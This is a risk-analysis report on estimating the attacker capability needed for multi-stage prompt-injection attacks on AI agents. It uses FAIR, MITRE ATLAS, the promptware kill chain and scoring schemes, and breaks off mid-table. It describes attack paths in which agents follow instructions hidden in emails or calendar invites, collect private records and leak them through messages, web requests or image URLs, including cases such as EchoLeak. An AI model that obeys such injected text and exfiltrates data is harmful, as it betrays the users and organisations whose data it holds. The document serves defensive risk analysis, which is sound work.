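# Estimating the Attacker Capability Needed for Multi-Stage Attacks on AI Agents

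## What is being estimated, and the FAIR terms it uses

Cyber risk analysts estimate how often an organisation is likely to suffer a particular loss and how much the loss will cost. For a company that uses an AI agent, part of that work is judging who could carry out a given attack on the agent. The company should expect many attempts and many successes if almost anyone with an email account could do it, but the same weakness matters much less if only a few well-funded teams could. The analyst therefore has to estimate the skill, time and resources that the attack demands. Attacks on agents complicate this estimate because they usually take several steps, each with its own difficulty.

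### Agents, prompt injection and a three-step attack

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools such as email, databases or code execution. The US standards agency NIST says in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that such a system consists of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions.

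The FAIR Institute, an industry body that promotes quantitative risk analysis, distinguishes agents from automated workflows in its article *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* (2026). It says that a workflow has a well-defined process, while an agent has a well-defined goal. Because an agent decides as it runs which tools to use and in what order, a risk analyst cannot work out the possible attacks from a flow chart.

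Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. The attacker need not be a user of the system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party who inserts malicious instructions into the material the model is working on. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. If so, an attacker may need skill at deception more than skill at programming.

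The weakness arises because a language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology has no inherent way to tell instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, or mark untrusted text as data, but these measures add a distinction that the model itself lacks. The NCSC therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can coerce into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit.

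This also explains why such attacks have steps. The outsider has no access to the company's files and has to use the agent's. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack of this kind as pairing an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, with a dangerous "sink", such as a network connection or a cloud service, through which data can change or leak. Misleading the agent does its owner no harm until the agent reaches a sink, which may take several steps.

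Take an invented company whose support agent reads customer email, can query customer records and can send messages. An attacker wants other customers' data. The execution path, meaning the ordered steps an attacker must complete from first contact to loss, has three steps:

1. The agent follows instructions hidden in an email.
2. The agent fetches other customers' records.
3. The records leave the company.

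Any of these steps can fail even if the others would have worked. The model may treat the hidden text as part of a customer's complaint and ignore it. The database may release only the records of the customer who wrote in. A filter or a human reviewer may hold back the outgoing message. Skill at persuasive writing helps an attacker against the model but may be useless against a database permission.

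A path can have more steps than the attacker performs. In EchoLeak, a real case on the UT Austin slides, a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files. The sender of such an email finishes their own work before sending it and then has to rely on the agent to carry out the remaining steps.

The support agent violates Meta's Rule of Two, a design heuristic that says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The support agent has all three, and each makes one step of the path possible, so removing any one of them removes the path. For an agent that has all three without human approval or some other check, the FAIR Institute puts the probability that a targeted prompt injection succeeds near 1.0, but it gives no data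 for that figure.

An attack similar to the example has already happened. In the FAIR Institute's *In Case You Missed It*, a 2026 summary of a panel discussion, Abhiram Arikapudi, a security engineering director at the software company Databricks, describes how attackers took over roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through a Meta support bot. The bot accepted strangers' claims that they owned an account, had access to user profiles, and could replace the email address on a profile without human verification. The attack followed a similar path to the example, though the harm came from changing a record rather than sending one out.

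### The frequency side of FAIR

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a model that splits risk into the frequency and the magnitude of loss. Attacker capability is a factor in the frequency.

The FAIR Institute and The Open Group each maintain definitions of the FAIR terms. The FAIR Institute publishes its definitions in the *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model*, Version 3.0 (2025). The Open Group publishes its definitions in the *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* (2021), and the procedure for estimating in a companion document, the *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* (2021). *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (Linford and Brouch, 2025) announced newer editions, O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1. These editions only account for a new governance function in a related NIST framework and make small edits for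 consistency, so the 2021 definitions should still be reliable.

| Factor | Definition | Unit | In the support-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss event frequency (LEF) | How often, in a given period, an attacker's actions harm the asset | Events per year | How many times a year customer records leave the company |
| Threat event frequency (TEF) | How often, in a given period, an attacker acts against the asset, successfully or not | Events per year | How many emails with hidden instructions arrive in a year |
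| Susceptibility | The probability that a threat event becomes a loss event | 0 to 100% | The share of those emails that end with records leaving |
| Threat capability (TCap) | The skill, time and resources an attacker can apply | Percentile of attackers | How able the senders of those emails are |
| Resistance strength (RS) | The percentile of attackers that the defences can be expected to withstand | Percentile of attackers | How able a sender the company's defences can stop |

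A threat event occurs when an attacker acts against an asset, whether or not the action succeeds. The Open Group's example is a hacker who attacks a web server and fails, which is a threat event but not a loss event. The analyst has to define the harm before counting events. In the support-agent example, the harm is the records being sent out, so an email that gets the agent to fetch records but not send them is a threat event but not a loss event.

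Loss event frequency equals threat event frequency times susceptibility. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, a malicious insider tries to misuse privileged access 0.1 times a year, and each attempt has a 25% chance of causing a loss. That makes 0.025 loss events a year, or one every 40 years.

Older FAIR material uses other names for the same factors. The Open Group calls susceptibility "vulnerability" but accepts both words. "Vulnerability" is confusing because most security staff use it to mean a software flaw, whereas FAIR's factor is a probability. Version 3.0 of the FAIR Institute's standard chose "susceptibility", and it uses "resistance strength" where some earlier versions had "difficulty" (Tucker, *FAIR Standards Update*).

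The sub-factors of threat event frequency are how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. According to the FAIR Institute, a rational attacker's decision to act depends on the value they see in the target, the effort they expect and the risk they expect to run. A path that looks difficult should therefore reduce loss in two ways, because fewer attackers try it and fewer of those who try succeed. The Open Group nonetheless assumes that the factors are independent. An analyst who lowers susceptibility because a path is hard, but doesn't also lower the number of attempts, may overstate the risk.

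An analyst can arrive at susceptibility by either of two routes. With records of past attacks, it is simply the fraction of threat events that became loss events. Without them, the analyst estimates threat capability and resistance strength and compares the two:

Susceptibility = Pr(TCap > RS)

Susceptibility is the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. The Open Group advises analysts to estimate at the highest level of the tree that their data allow, and to break a factor into its parts only when that helps. A company with a newly deployed agent rarely has a history of attacks to count, so its analysts usually have to estimate capability and resistance strength. Estimating these also helps them compare possible defences, because a new control changes resistance strength directly.

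### Reading the percentile scale

Threat capability and resistance strength are both percentiles. If 100 people representing everyone who might attack were lined up from least to most capable, a defence with a resistance strength of 80 would stop the first 80 and fail against the last 20. If attackers were drawn at random from that line, susceptibility would be 20%.

A threat community is a group of possible attackers who share key characteristics, such as organised criminals, and its members cluster in one part of the capability scale. In The Open Group's example, a password resists attackers up to the 80th percentile, so it should usually fail against a community estimated at around the 90th.

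Since nobody knows the exact percentiles, analysts give each factor as a range. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from each range, checks whether capability exceeds strength, and repeats this thousands of times. Susceptibility is the share of draws in which capability exceeds strength.

The FAIR Institute illustrates threat capability with a community between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and resistance strength with a control between the 70th and 90th. If every value within each range is equally likely, susceptibility is 2.5%. Moving the community up 20 points, to between 70 and 95, while keeping the control the same raises susceptibility 24-fold, to 60%. A 20-point error in estimating the attackers' capability can therefore outweigh everything else in the analysis.

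The misjudgement is also easy to make, because attackers and security controls have no shared physical unit. The FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* explains the comparison with a weight hanging from a rope: capability is the weight, resistance strength is the load the rope can bear, and susceptibility is the probability that the rope breaks. The weight and the load can be measured in the same unit, but The Open Group concedes that security controls have no baseline scale as well defined as the one for ropes. The FAIR Institute calls threat capability an "abstract measurement", as opposed to an empirical one.

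It is also unclear whom the scale ranks. A summary table in O-RT describes threat capability as an attacker's rank within a threat community, while O-RA describes it as a position among all potential attackers. The second reading is more useful. The password example makes sense only on that reading, because a whole community could not sit near the 90th percentile of a scale that ranked only its own members.

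O-RA also treats skill as relative to the means of attack, which is important for attacks with several steps. The Open Group's example is a network engineer who is proficient at technical attacks but could not carry out a complex accounting fraud. In the support-agent example, the email has to mislead a language model, while getting at other customers' records may depend on a gap in the database permissions. An attacker could rank high at misleading the model and low at exploiting the gap, and a single percentile for the whole path hides the difference.

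### The FAIR Institute's proposal

The FAIR Institute's 2026 article on agents suggests using MITRE ATLAS to estimate the threat capability an adversary needs to carry out a multi-stage attack on an agent. ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. The article claims that ATLAS helps security teams assess the difficulty of an execution path, and that analysts can then quantify the capability required.

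The suggestion is two sentences long and includes no procedure. The article's two case studies do not apply it. They use event frequencies and sums of money, and never place an attacker on the percentile scale. The suggestion is also not a standard. The article adapts FAIR-AIR, the FAIR Institute's approach to AI risk, which Tucker classes as a best-practice use of FAIR. The Institute's *Building Out the FAIR CRM Framework*, a 2026 account of its standards work, still treats AI risk as only a candidate for inclusion in the wider framework.

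What the proposal would produce is a required capability: the lowest capability with which an attacker can be expected to complete a given execution path. FAIR has no factor of that name. Threat capability describes attackers and resistance strength describes defences, while required capability describes a path, so whether it can go straight into the formula for susceptibility is an open question. Reaching a figure for it, and then using the figure, takes five separate judgements:

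1. **What the steps are.** The analyst has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and whether the attacker could skip any or go around them.
2. **How hard each step is.** The answer depends on the defences this particular company has, as well as on the technique.
3. **How the steps combine.** The path may be only as hard as its hardest step. It may also be harder than that, since one email has to get through all three.
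4. **Where the result belongs in FAIR.** A statement such as "this takes a skilled specialist two weeks" is not yet a percentile, and the analyst must also choose which factor it informs.
5. **How capable the likely attackers are.** A requirement at the 70th percentile means little until the analyst knows who is interested in the company's customer records and what those people, with whatever tools they have, can do.

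## Writing the attack down as a path of steps

An analyst can start with the loss and work backwards. For the invented support agent, the loss is other customers' records leaving the company. Records can leave only through a tool that sends data out, so the analyst lists those tools and asks what has to happen before the agent uses one. The agent has to hold the records, and before that it has to be acting on an outsider's instructions. The analyst stops at something an outsider controls, which here is the text of an email. The execution path is this list of findings in reverse order, from the email to the loss.

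In its ATLAS knowledge base, MITRE (2026) gives similar advice to red teams, who test a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. It recommends drawing a diagram of the system's components, data flows, trust boundaries, outside services and the points where a person makes a decision. The data flows are possible routes for the attacker, and the human decisions are possible obstacles.

The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the path. A workable rule is to begin a new step wherever a different defence could stop the attack. Without this rule, one step could cover both an easy obstacle and a hard one, and no single difficulty rating would fit it. In the example, the rule gives the three steps listed, because each faces a different defence. If a spam filter might also stop the email, getting the email past the filter becomes a fourth step.

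Attackers also prepare before first contact, for example by studying the company's products or setting up a server to receive the data. This preparation falls outside the path as defined, but it takes time and money, so the analyst should count it towards the step it serves.

### What ATLAS contains

ATLAS gives analysts a shared vocabulary for the steps. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a stage, such as Exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way to achieve that aim, such as sending the data through one of the agent's tools, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. Mitigations are defences, each linked to the techniques it hinders. Case studies describe real attacks and researchers' exercises as a series of techniques.

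The catalogue has grown quickly since version 5.0.0, which introduced the first techniques written for agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for that version, and the July 2026 data include what MITRE has added since.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 68 |

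MITRE developed the first agent techniques in its catalogue with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The catalogue now covers planting instructions in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and publishing malicious tools for agents to install. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes attackers who use an agent to search document stores, code repositories and email for passwords. The sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, dates from October 2025 and covers moving from one system to another. MITRE says in that entry that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

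*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so an analyst should record which release a path relies on.

MITRE's case studies already describe attacks as paths, recording the technique and tactic for each step and the step it leads to. In the lowest-numbered case, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to get malicious network traffic past a detector. They found a published paper on a similar detector, collected a data set, trained a stand-in model, altered samples of malicious traffic, tested and adjusted them, and then evaded the real detector.

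That case also shows that an analyst has to take the order of an attack's steps from the system under study, not from the layout of ATLAS. ATLAS arranges its tactics as the columns of a matrix, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* suggests that reading them from left to right traces an attack from start to finish. But the Palo Alto researchers carried out three steps of AI Attack Staging, which means preparing the attack on the model, before the evasion, even though AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth column and Defense Evasion is the eighth.

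A case study also mostly describes one route that worked. It rarely covers failed attempts or easier routes that nobody tried, so an analyst who copies that route may miss an easier one.

### Technique maturity

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity label, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. There are three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
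- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

If a technique is realized, at least one real attacker had enough skill, time and resources to use it against at least one target. But that attacker may have been an amateur or an intelligence service, and may have succeeded at once or after many failures. The target may also have had weaker defences than the company in the analysis.

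The labels do not rank techniques by difficulty either. In the July 2026 data, searching a company's technical blog for useful information is labeled only "feasible", while publishing a poisoned AI model is labeled "realized". Almost anyone can read a blog and far fewer people can build a poisoned model, but MITRE has recorded stronger evidence for publishing poisoned models. A technique may also keep a low label because victims never noticed it, or because attackers had something easier to use.

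Besides the maturity label, an ATLAS technique record holds a name, a description, references, dates, the kinds of system affected, identifiers and sometimes a link to the matching entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It has no field for difficulty or for related measures such as skill, time, cost or success rate. Some case studies mention effort in passing, but not in a way that lets an analyst compare techniques.

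MITRE advises red teams to define the adversary's knowledge, capabilities and resources themselves when they build their threat model. This limits the FAIR Institute's proposal, because ATLAS can help an analyst name the steps of a path, but the estimate of how hard those steps are has to come from another source.

Maturity also applies to single techniques, not whole paths. Real attackers may have used every technique on a path even if no one has combined them against one system. MITRE classifies EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft Copilot, as an exercise by researchers. It notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence real attackers had exploited it.

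### A staged model of attacks on language-model applications

ATLAS covers attacks on every kind of AI system, including image classifiers and malware detectors. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, offer a narrower model. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide such attacks into seven stages:

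1. **Initial access:** the attacker's instructions enter the text that the model is processing.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the instructions get the model to do something that its training or its developer forbids, which is known as jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt makes the model reveal what data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond one session, for example in the agent's memory.
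5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends the compromised agent new instructions.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker causes the intended harm, such as theft of data.

Few attacks use all seven stages. Brodt and colleagues say attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time. The main fixed dependency is that command and control requires persistence. Of the 36 incidents and studies they examined, only one included reconnaissance and two included command and control. They report in their abstract that at least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at 15 or more. Their table of incidents supports the higher figure.

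They also find that attacks have become longer, from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five from 2024 onwards. A longer attack does not necessarily need a more capable attacker, however. Persistence and lateral movement often make the harm last longer or spread further, but the first theft may not depend on them, so an analyst should include a stage in the path only if the loss under study requires it.

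The two schemes divide the support-agent attack differently:

| Step in the example | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS technique | Promptware stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions hidden in an email | Execution | Prompt injection | Initial access, then privilege escalation if the model would otherwise refuse |
| The agent fetches other customers' records | Collection | Collecting data from AI services | Actions on objective |
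| The records leave the company | Exfiltration | Exfiltration through an agent's tool | Actions on objective |

For this attack, the ATLAS division is more useful to a risk analyst because the database permissions and the outgoing-message filter are separate defences, and the promptware model combines the steps that face them into one stage. However, the promptware model separates getting text in front of the AI model from getting the AI model to obey it, which helps when the company has one defence against each.

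The same word can also mean different things in the two schemes. In ATLAS, Reconnaissance is the attacker's research on the target, often before the attack begins. Brodt and colleagues use the word for probing the target from inside through the injected prompt, which would fall under Discovery in ATLAS. An analyst who mixes the schemes could count the same work twice or miss the preparation.

Other researchers have not agreed on how to divide an attack into steps. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) maps the parts of an injected prompt to the promptware stages and finds that one part can serve several stages and one stage can involve several parts. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, leaves reconnaissance, persistence and lateral movement out of its scheme because they belong to the attack's life cycle. The number of steps in a path is therefore a poor measure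 of difficulty, since it depends partly on the scheme used.

### Attack trees and missing routes

An attack tree can show several routes to the attacker's goal, while a list of steps can show only one. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised this notation in the late 1990s. The goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below it are the ways of reaching it. The attacker needs every branch under an "and" node to succeed, but only one under an "or" node.

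Suppose the company has also let its support agent open web pages, so that it can check the status of deliveries. A request for a web page carries information to whoever runs the site, so the records now have a second way out. EchoLeak used an exit of this kind. The tree for the support agent looks like this:

- Other customers' records leave the company (**and**: all three branches must succeed)
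  - The agent follows instructions hidden in an email
  - The agent fetches other customers' records
  - The records get out (**or**: either branch is enough)
    - The agent sends them in a message
    - The agent sends them in a web request

An attack graph shows the same relationships in a network, where several routes can share a step or lead to different harms. This suits cases such as one in ATLAS where researchers at the security company SafeBreach sent a calendar invitation to users of Google's Gemini assistant. The same opening steps led to deleted appointments, stolen data and control of household devices. A separate tree for each harm would repeat those steps.

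The "or" node has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that getting the records past the message filter takes an attacker at the 90th percentile, while getting them out through a web request, which nobody checks, takes one at the 60th. An analyst who forgot that the agent could open web pages would conclude that the last step stops 90 attackers out of 100, when it stops only 60.

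Leaving out a route either makes the attack look harder than it is or makes no difference. It can never make the attack look easier, because an attacker can always ignore an extra option. Leaving out a necessary step makes the attack look easier than it is, because the analyst overlooks an obstacle. Including a step that the attacker could skip makes the attack look harder than it is.

Overlooking a route is probably the more common mistake, since an analyst can trace one complete path and see no sign of another. When Microsoft researchers showed that a coding agent could expose a secret key, they identified four other channels that might also have leaked it, depending on how the owner had set up the system. In another case in ATLAS, OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses to stop data leaking through them, but researchers at the security company Radware found a variant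 that the restriction did not cover. An analyst who had marked that channel as closed would have judged the whole path impossible.

To look for missing routes, the analyst can check whether each of the agent's tools could carry data out, then go through the ATLAS tactics and check each technique that fits the system in the same way. This will not find undocumented techniques, and the analyst needs to repeat it whenever the company gives the agent a new tool, because each tool may add a branch.

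Some routes to the records avoid the agent. A thief could bribe an employee or steal a database password, for example. These routes belong in the tree if the analyst wants to know how capable someone must be to steal the records by any means. If the question is how much risk the agent adds, they belong in a separate analysis, and the path's required capability then applies only to attacks through the agent.

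## Rating how hard each step is

ATLAS does not rate difficulty, so the analyst needs another scheme to do so. In some common schemes, a high score means the attack demands a lot of the attacker, while in others it means the weakness is serious, often because the attack is easy. An analyst who treats a high severity score as a high difficulty rating will rate easy attacks as hard.

### What an attacker needs

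The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, offer the most direct measure of what an attacker needs. Their evaluation methodology, the counterpart of ISO/IEC 18045, calls it attack potential and gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; each further month adds 2 or 3 points, reaching 17 at six months; anything longer 19 |
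| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is not possible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs only Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

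Money has no separate row and counts mainly under equipment, since bespoke equipment includes anything very expensive. The chance of being noticed counts under window of opportunity, because an attacker who needs long access is more likely to be caught. If an attack takes two weeks of access and guards would find the intruder sooner, it is impossible however skilled the intruder is.

The factors can partly replace one another. An expert may finish in a day what takes a beginner a month, and a good tool can make up for a lack of expertise. When more than one combination would work, the evaluator should use the one that demands less of the attacker, according to the Common Criteria. This rule matters when a security specialist rates a step, because the specialist may think first of an elegant method and overlook a crude one that a less skilled attacker could use.

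Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, working out how to exploit it and carrying out the attack. The first person to attack a system in a new way has to do all of this, but once someone publishes a method or freely distributes a tool, others only have to use it. A step can become much easier on the day an example appears online, so the analyst should date each rating and note what was public at the time.

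The Common Criteria treat motivation as part of attack potential in principle, but the table gives no points for it. That suits a FAIR analysis, which already accounts for motivation when estimating how often attackers act.

The scheme needs some adapting for agents. It rates a complete attack, but the analyst wants a rating for each step. The Common Criteria also say that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Finally, the basic model leaves out reliance on unlikely chance occurrences, although an evaluator may use chance to justify a different rating. This matters for agents because chance is part of nearly every attack on a language model.

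### Severity scores

Security teams are more likely to have a severity score to hand. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), known as CVSS, rates weaknesses in software, hardware and firmware from 0 to 10. FIRST is a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Five of the CVSS metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness:

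| Metric | What it describes | Values, from easiest for the attacker to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get around built-in security measures | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements | Whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target system | None, Present |
| Privileges Required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
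| User Interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None, Passive, Active |

These metrics capture part of what an attacker needs. Most outsiders, for instance, can't carry out an attack that needs administrator rights. But FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the weakness perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target, so the rating leaves out the work of discovery. Attack Complexity also excludes how long an attack takes and how many attempts it needs.

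CVSS then combines the five metrics with others that describe the damage to produce a severity score. Two weaknesses can have similar scores because one is easy to exploit and the other does great harm. An analyst estimating attacker capability should therefore use the individual metrics rather than the overall score.

Even the individual metrics are of little use for rating how hard a prompt injection is. The first step of the support-agent attack would get the easiest value for Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction, because anyone can send the email and the agent reads it without any user action. Almost any email attack on that agent would get the same three values, however often it works.

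A model's training to resist injection is also hard to classify, because the model usually, but not always, ignores hidden instructions. The training is a security measure, which suggests high Attack Complexity, but FIRST reserves that metric for measures that always stop an attacker who does nothing to get around them. Attacks that succeed only occasionally come under Attack Requirements, but that metric covers conditions whose main purpose is not security.

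OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has built a score for agents on top of CVSS. It is called AIVSS, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to rate 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system from Google that lets shopping agents make payments for people. The formula is:

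AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) / 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the sum of ten factors that can make an agent more dangerous, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of the threats, an attacker plants misleading text in material such as a shop's catalogue, so that the agent prepares a payment the user never intended. The scoring goes like this:

- The CVSS base score is 8.3. The attacker can work over the network, needs no privileges and faces low complexity, though the user has to take some passive part.
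- Autonomy, tool use, memory, dynamic identity and interaction between agents each get 0.5. Unpredictability, goal-driven planning, awareness of context and opacity each get 1, and self-modification gets 0. The sum is 6.5.
- The threat multiplier is 0.97, because the attack exists as a proof of concept and nobody has seen it used against a live system.
- The mitigation factor is 1, because Aviv and colleagues assumed that there were no defences.

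The average of 8.3 and 6.5 is 7.4, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 7.2, just inside the High band of 7.0 to 8.9.

That number describes how serious the threat is but gives little information about who could carry it out. In another threat from the study, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation that was meant to work once. This threat scores 6.3 when the shopping side is a single agent and 6.7 when several agents work together, because they can reuse the authorisation at the same time. The score rose because the possible harm grew, but the attack did not require a more capable attacker.

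Unpredictability can push the score in the wrong direction for a measure of difficulty. It makes any single attempt less certain to work, yet a full mark for it adds about half a point to the final score. This increase is defensible in a measure of severity, since unpredictable systems are harder to secure.

Aviv and colleagues found that people apply the rubric consistently. Eight independent raters matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Their distinction between access and knowledge also helps with rating steps. An attacker must have access, such as control of a tool server, while knowledge of the system makes the attack easier or more likely to work.

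Since version 0.5 of AIVSS, Huang (2026) has announced version 0.8, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, published in March. The new version includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank things without fixing the distance between them. The caveat applies equally to attack potential. A step rated twelve points is harder than one rated six, but there is no reason to think it is twice as hard.

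### MATRA: skill and defences as separate ratings

None of these schemes compares a particular attacker with a particular step. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for AI agents that does. The analyst draws a diagram of the system, asks its owner which harms would matter most, and builds an attack tree for each one. The lowest level of each tree contains vectors, concrete ways of carrying out a technique in this system, such as hiding instructions in a support email. The analyst then gives each vector two ratings.

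Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector needs:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works given the controls the company already has. With no relevant control it is high, and effective controls bring it down. A second matrix combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the vector:

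| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst gives each of the attacker's objectives the likelihood of its easiest vector, then uses the likelihood of the least likely objective for the whole scenario. The analyst combines that likelihood with the impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9. If the impact is high, a low likelihood gives 3, a moderate one 6 and a high one 9.

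Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web and send messages. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking service and lets the agent handle customer support email. The attacker is a malicious customer with low capability who wants other customers' records, so the case closely resembles the support-agent example. The main difference is that this agent can query the whole database freely. No defence limits the agent's access to the records, so the tree's only two objectives are manipulating the agent and getting the data out.

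With the default settings, the risk is 9. The customer needs little skill to write the email, and nothing effective stands in the way.

The developer then runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that here has no network access. The risk is still 9. The sandbox keeps the agent from sending data out through commands, but the email tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put data into the address of an image in a chat message, and the data is sent out when the chat program automatically fetches the image.

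The risk falls to 3 once the developer restricts who the agent can email and strips suspicious web addresses from its output. These measures only make it harder to send data out. Manipulating the agent is as easy as before, because its job is to read customers' emails.

However, the fall to 3 depends on a disputable judgement about skill. In the second matrix, a vector with low residual success has a low overall likelihood only if the capability fit is moderate or low. If getting the data out took no more than low skill, the customer's fit would be high, the likelihood would be moderate and the risk would double to 6.

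Keeping the skill rating separate from the residual likelihood still helps, because when the developer adds a control, the analyst can change the residual likelihood and leave the skill rating alone. However, the analyst must avoid counting the same defence twice. For example, the analyst could treat a model's resistance to injection as raising the skill an attacker needs to write the email or as lowering the residual likelihood, but not both.

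The matrices are also coarse. An attacker with low capability fits a low-skill vector perfectly, so replacing that attacker with an expert does not change the rating. An attacker who lacks the skill still has a moderate likelihood of success if there are no controls. In FAIR, by contrast, an attacker whose capability is below the resistance strength fails. Van hamme and colleagues say that they kept the scales coarse to limit the subjectivity of expert judgement, and that data from red teams could improve the ratings.

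### When the same input works only sometimes

A step that relies on misleading a language model has both a minimum level of skill and an attempt success rate, the share of single attempts that succeed. The same hidden instruction may work in one email and fail in the next, because the model's output usually involves some randomness and depends on everything else in its input.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

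1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email has a 2% chance of success, a single email will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 emails, slightly better than even after 35, and about 87% after 100. A more skilled writer with a success rate of 20% would need 9 emails to reach the same 87%. The less skilled attacker has to send 91 more, but this takes almost no effort or money. Persistence can replace skill in this way whenever attempts take little effort or money and failures have no consequences.

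The formula's most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over many companies, and that one company in fifty has an agent that always obeys a certain email while the other forty-nine have agents that never do. Sending that email to one company 100 times then has a 2% chance of working, the same as sending it once. Real cases probably lie between this example and full independence, since some of the reasons an email fails will still be there the next time.

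Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees the agent's replies can adjust the next email, so the success rate may rise. If it does, the formula will give too low a figure.

Detection can matter more than the success rate. Suppose the company notices one in twenty failed emails and then permanently blocks the attacker. With a 2% success rate, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 2% / (2% + 98% × 5%), or about 29%, however many emails they are willing to send. If the attacker can open another account, much of that protection disappears.

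A limit on attempts works in a similar way, provided it really limits them. The Common Criteria give an example of a terminal that locks for an hour after the sixth wrong code. The count of wrong codes resets every five minutes, so an attacker who stops at five each time can try 60 codes an hour. With 5,026 possible codes, someone with no expertise would find the right one in about 42 hours on average, and the Common Criteria give this attack a single point.

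Repetition helps much less against ordinary software. If a database permission blocks a request, it will keep blocking that request however many times the attacker repeats it. Attack paths through an agent often include both kinds of obstacle, so the analyst should check whether retrying each step could change the outcome.

### Rating the support-agent path

The table rates the support agent's three steps using the Common Criteria's factors, with points in brackets. The points and percentiles are invented for illustration, and the percentiles refer to the whole population of potential attackers.

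| | Agent follows hidden instructions | Agent fetches other customers' records | Records leave the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week (1) | Up to two weeks (2) | Up to a week (1) |
| Expertise | Between layman and proficient (2) | Proficient (3) | Proficient (3) |
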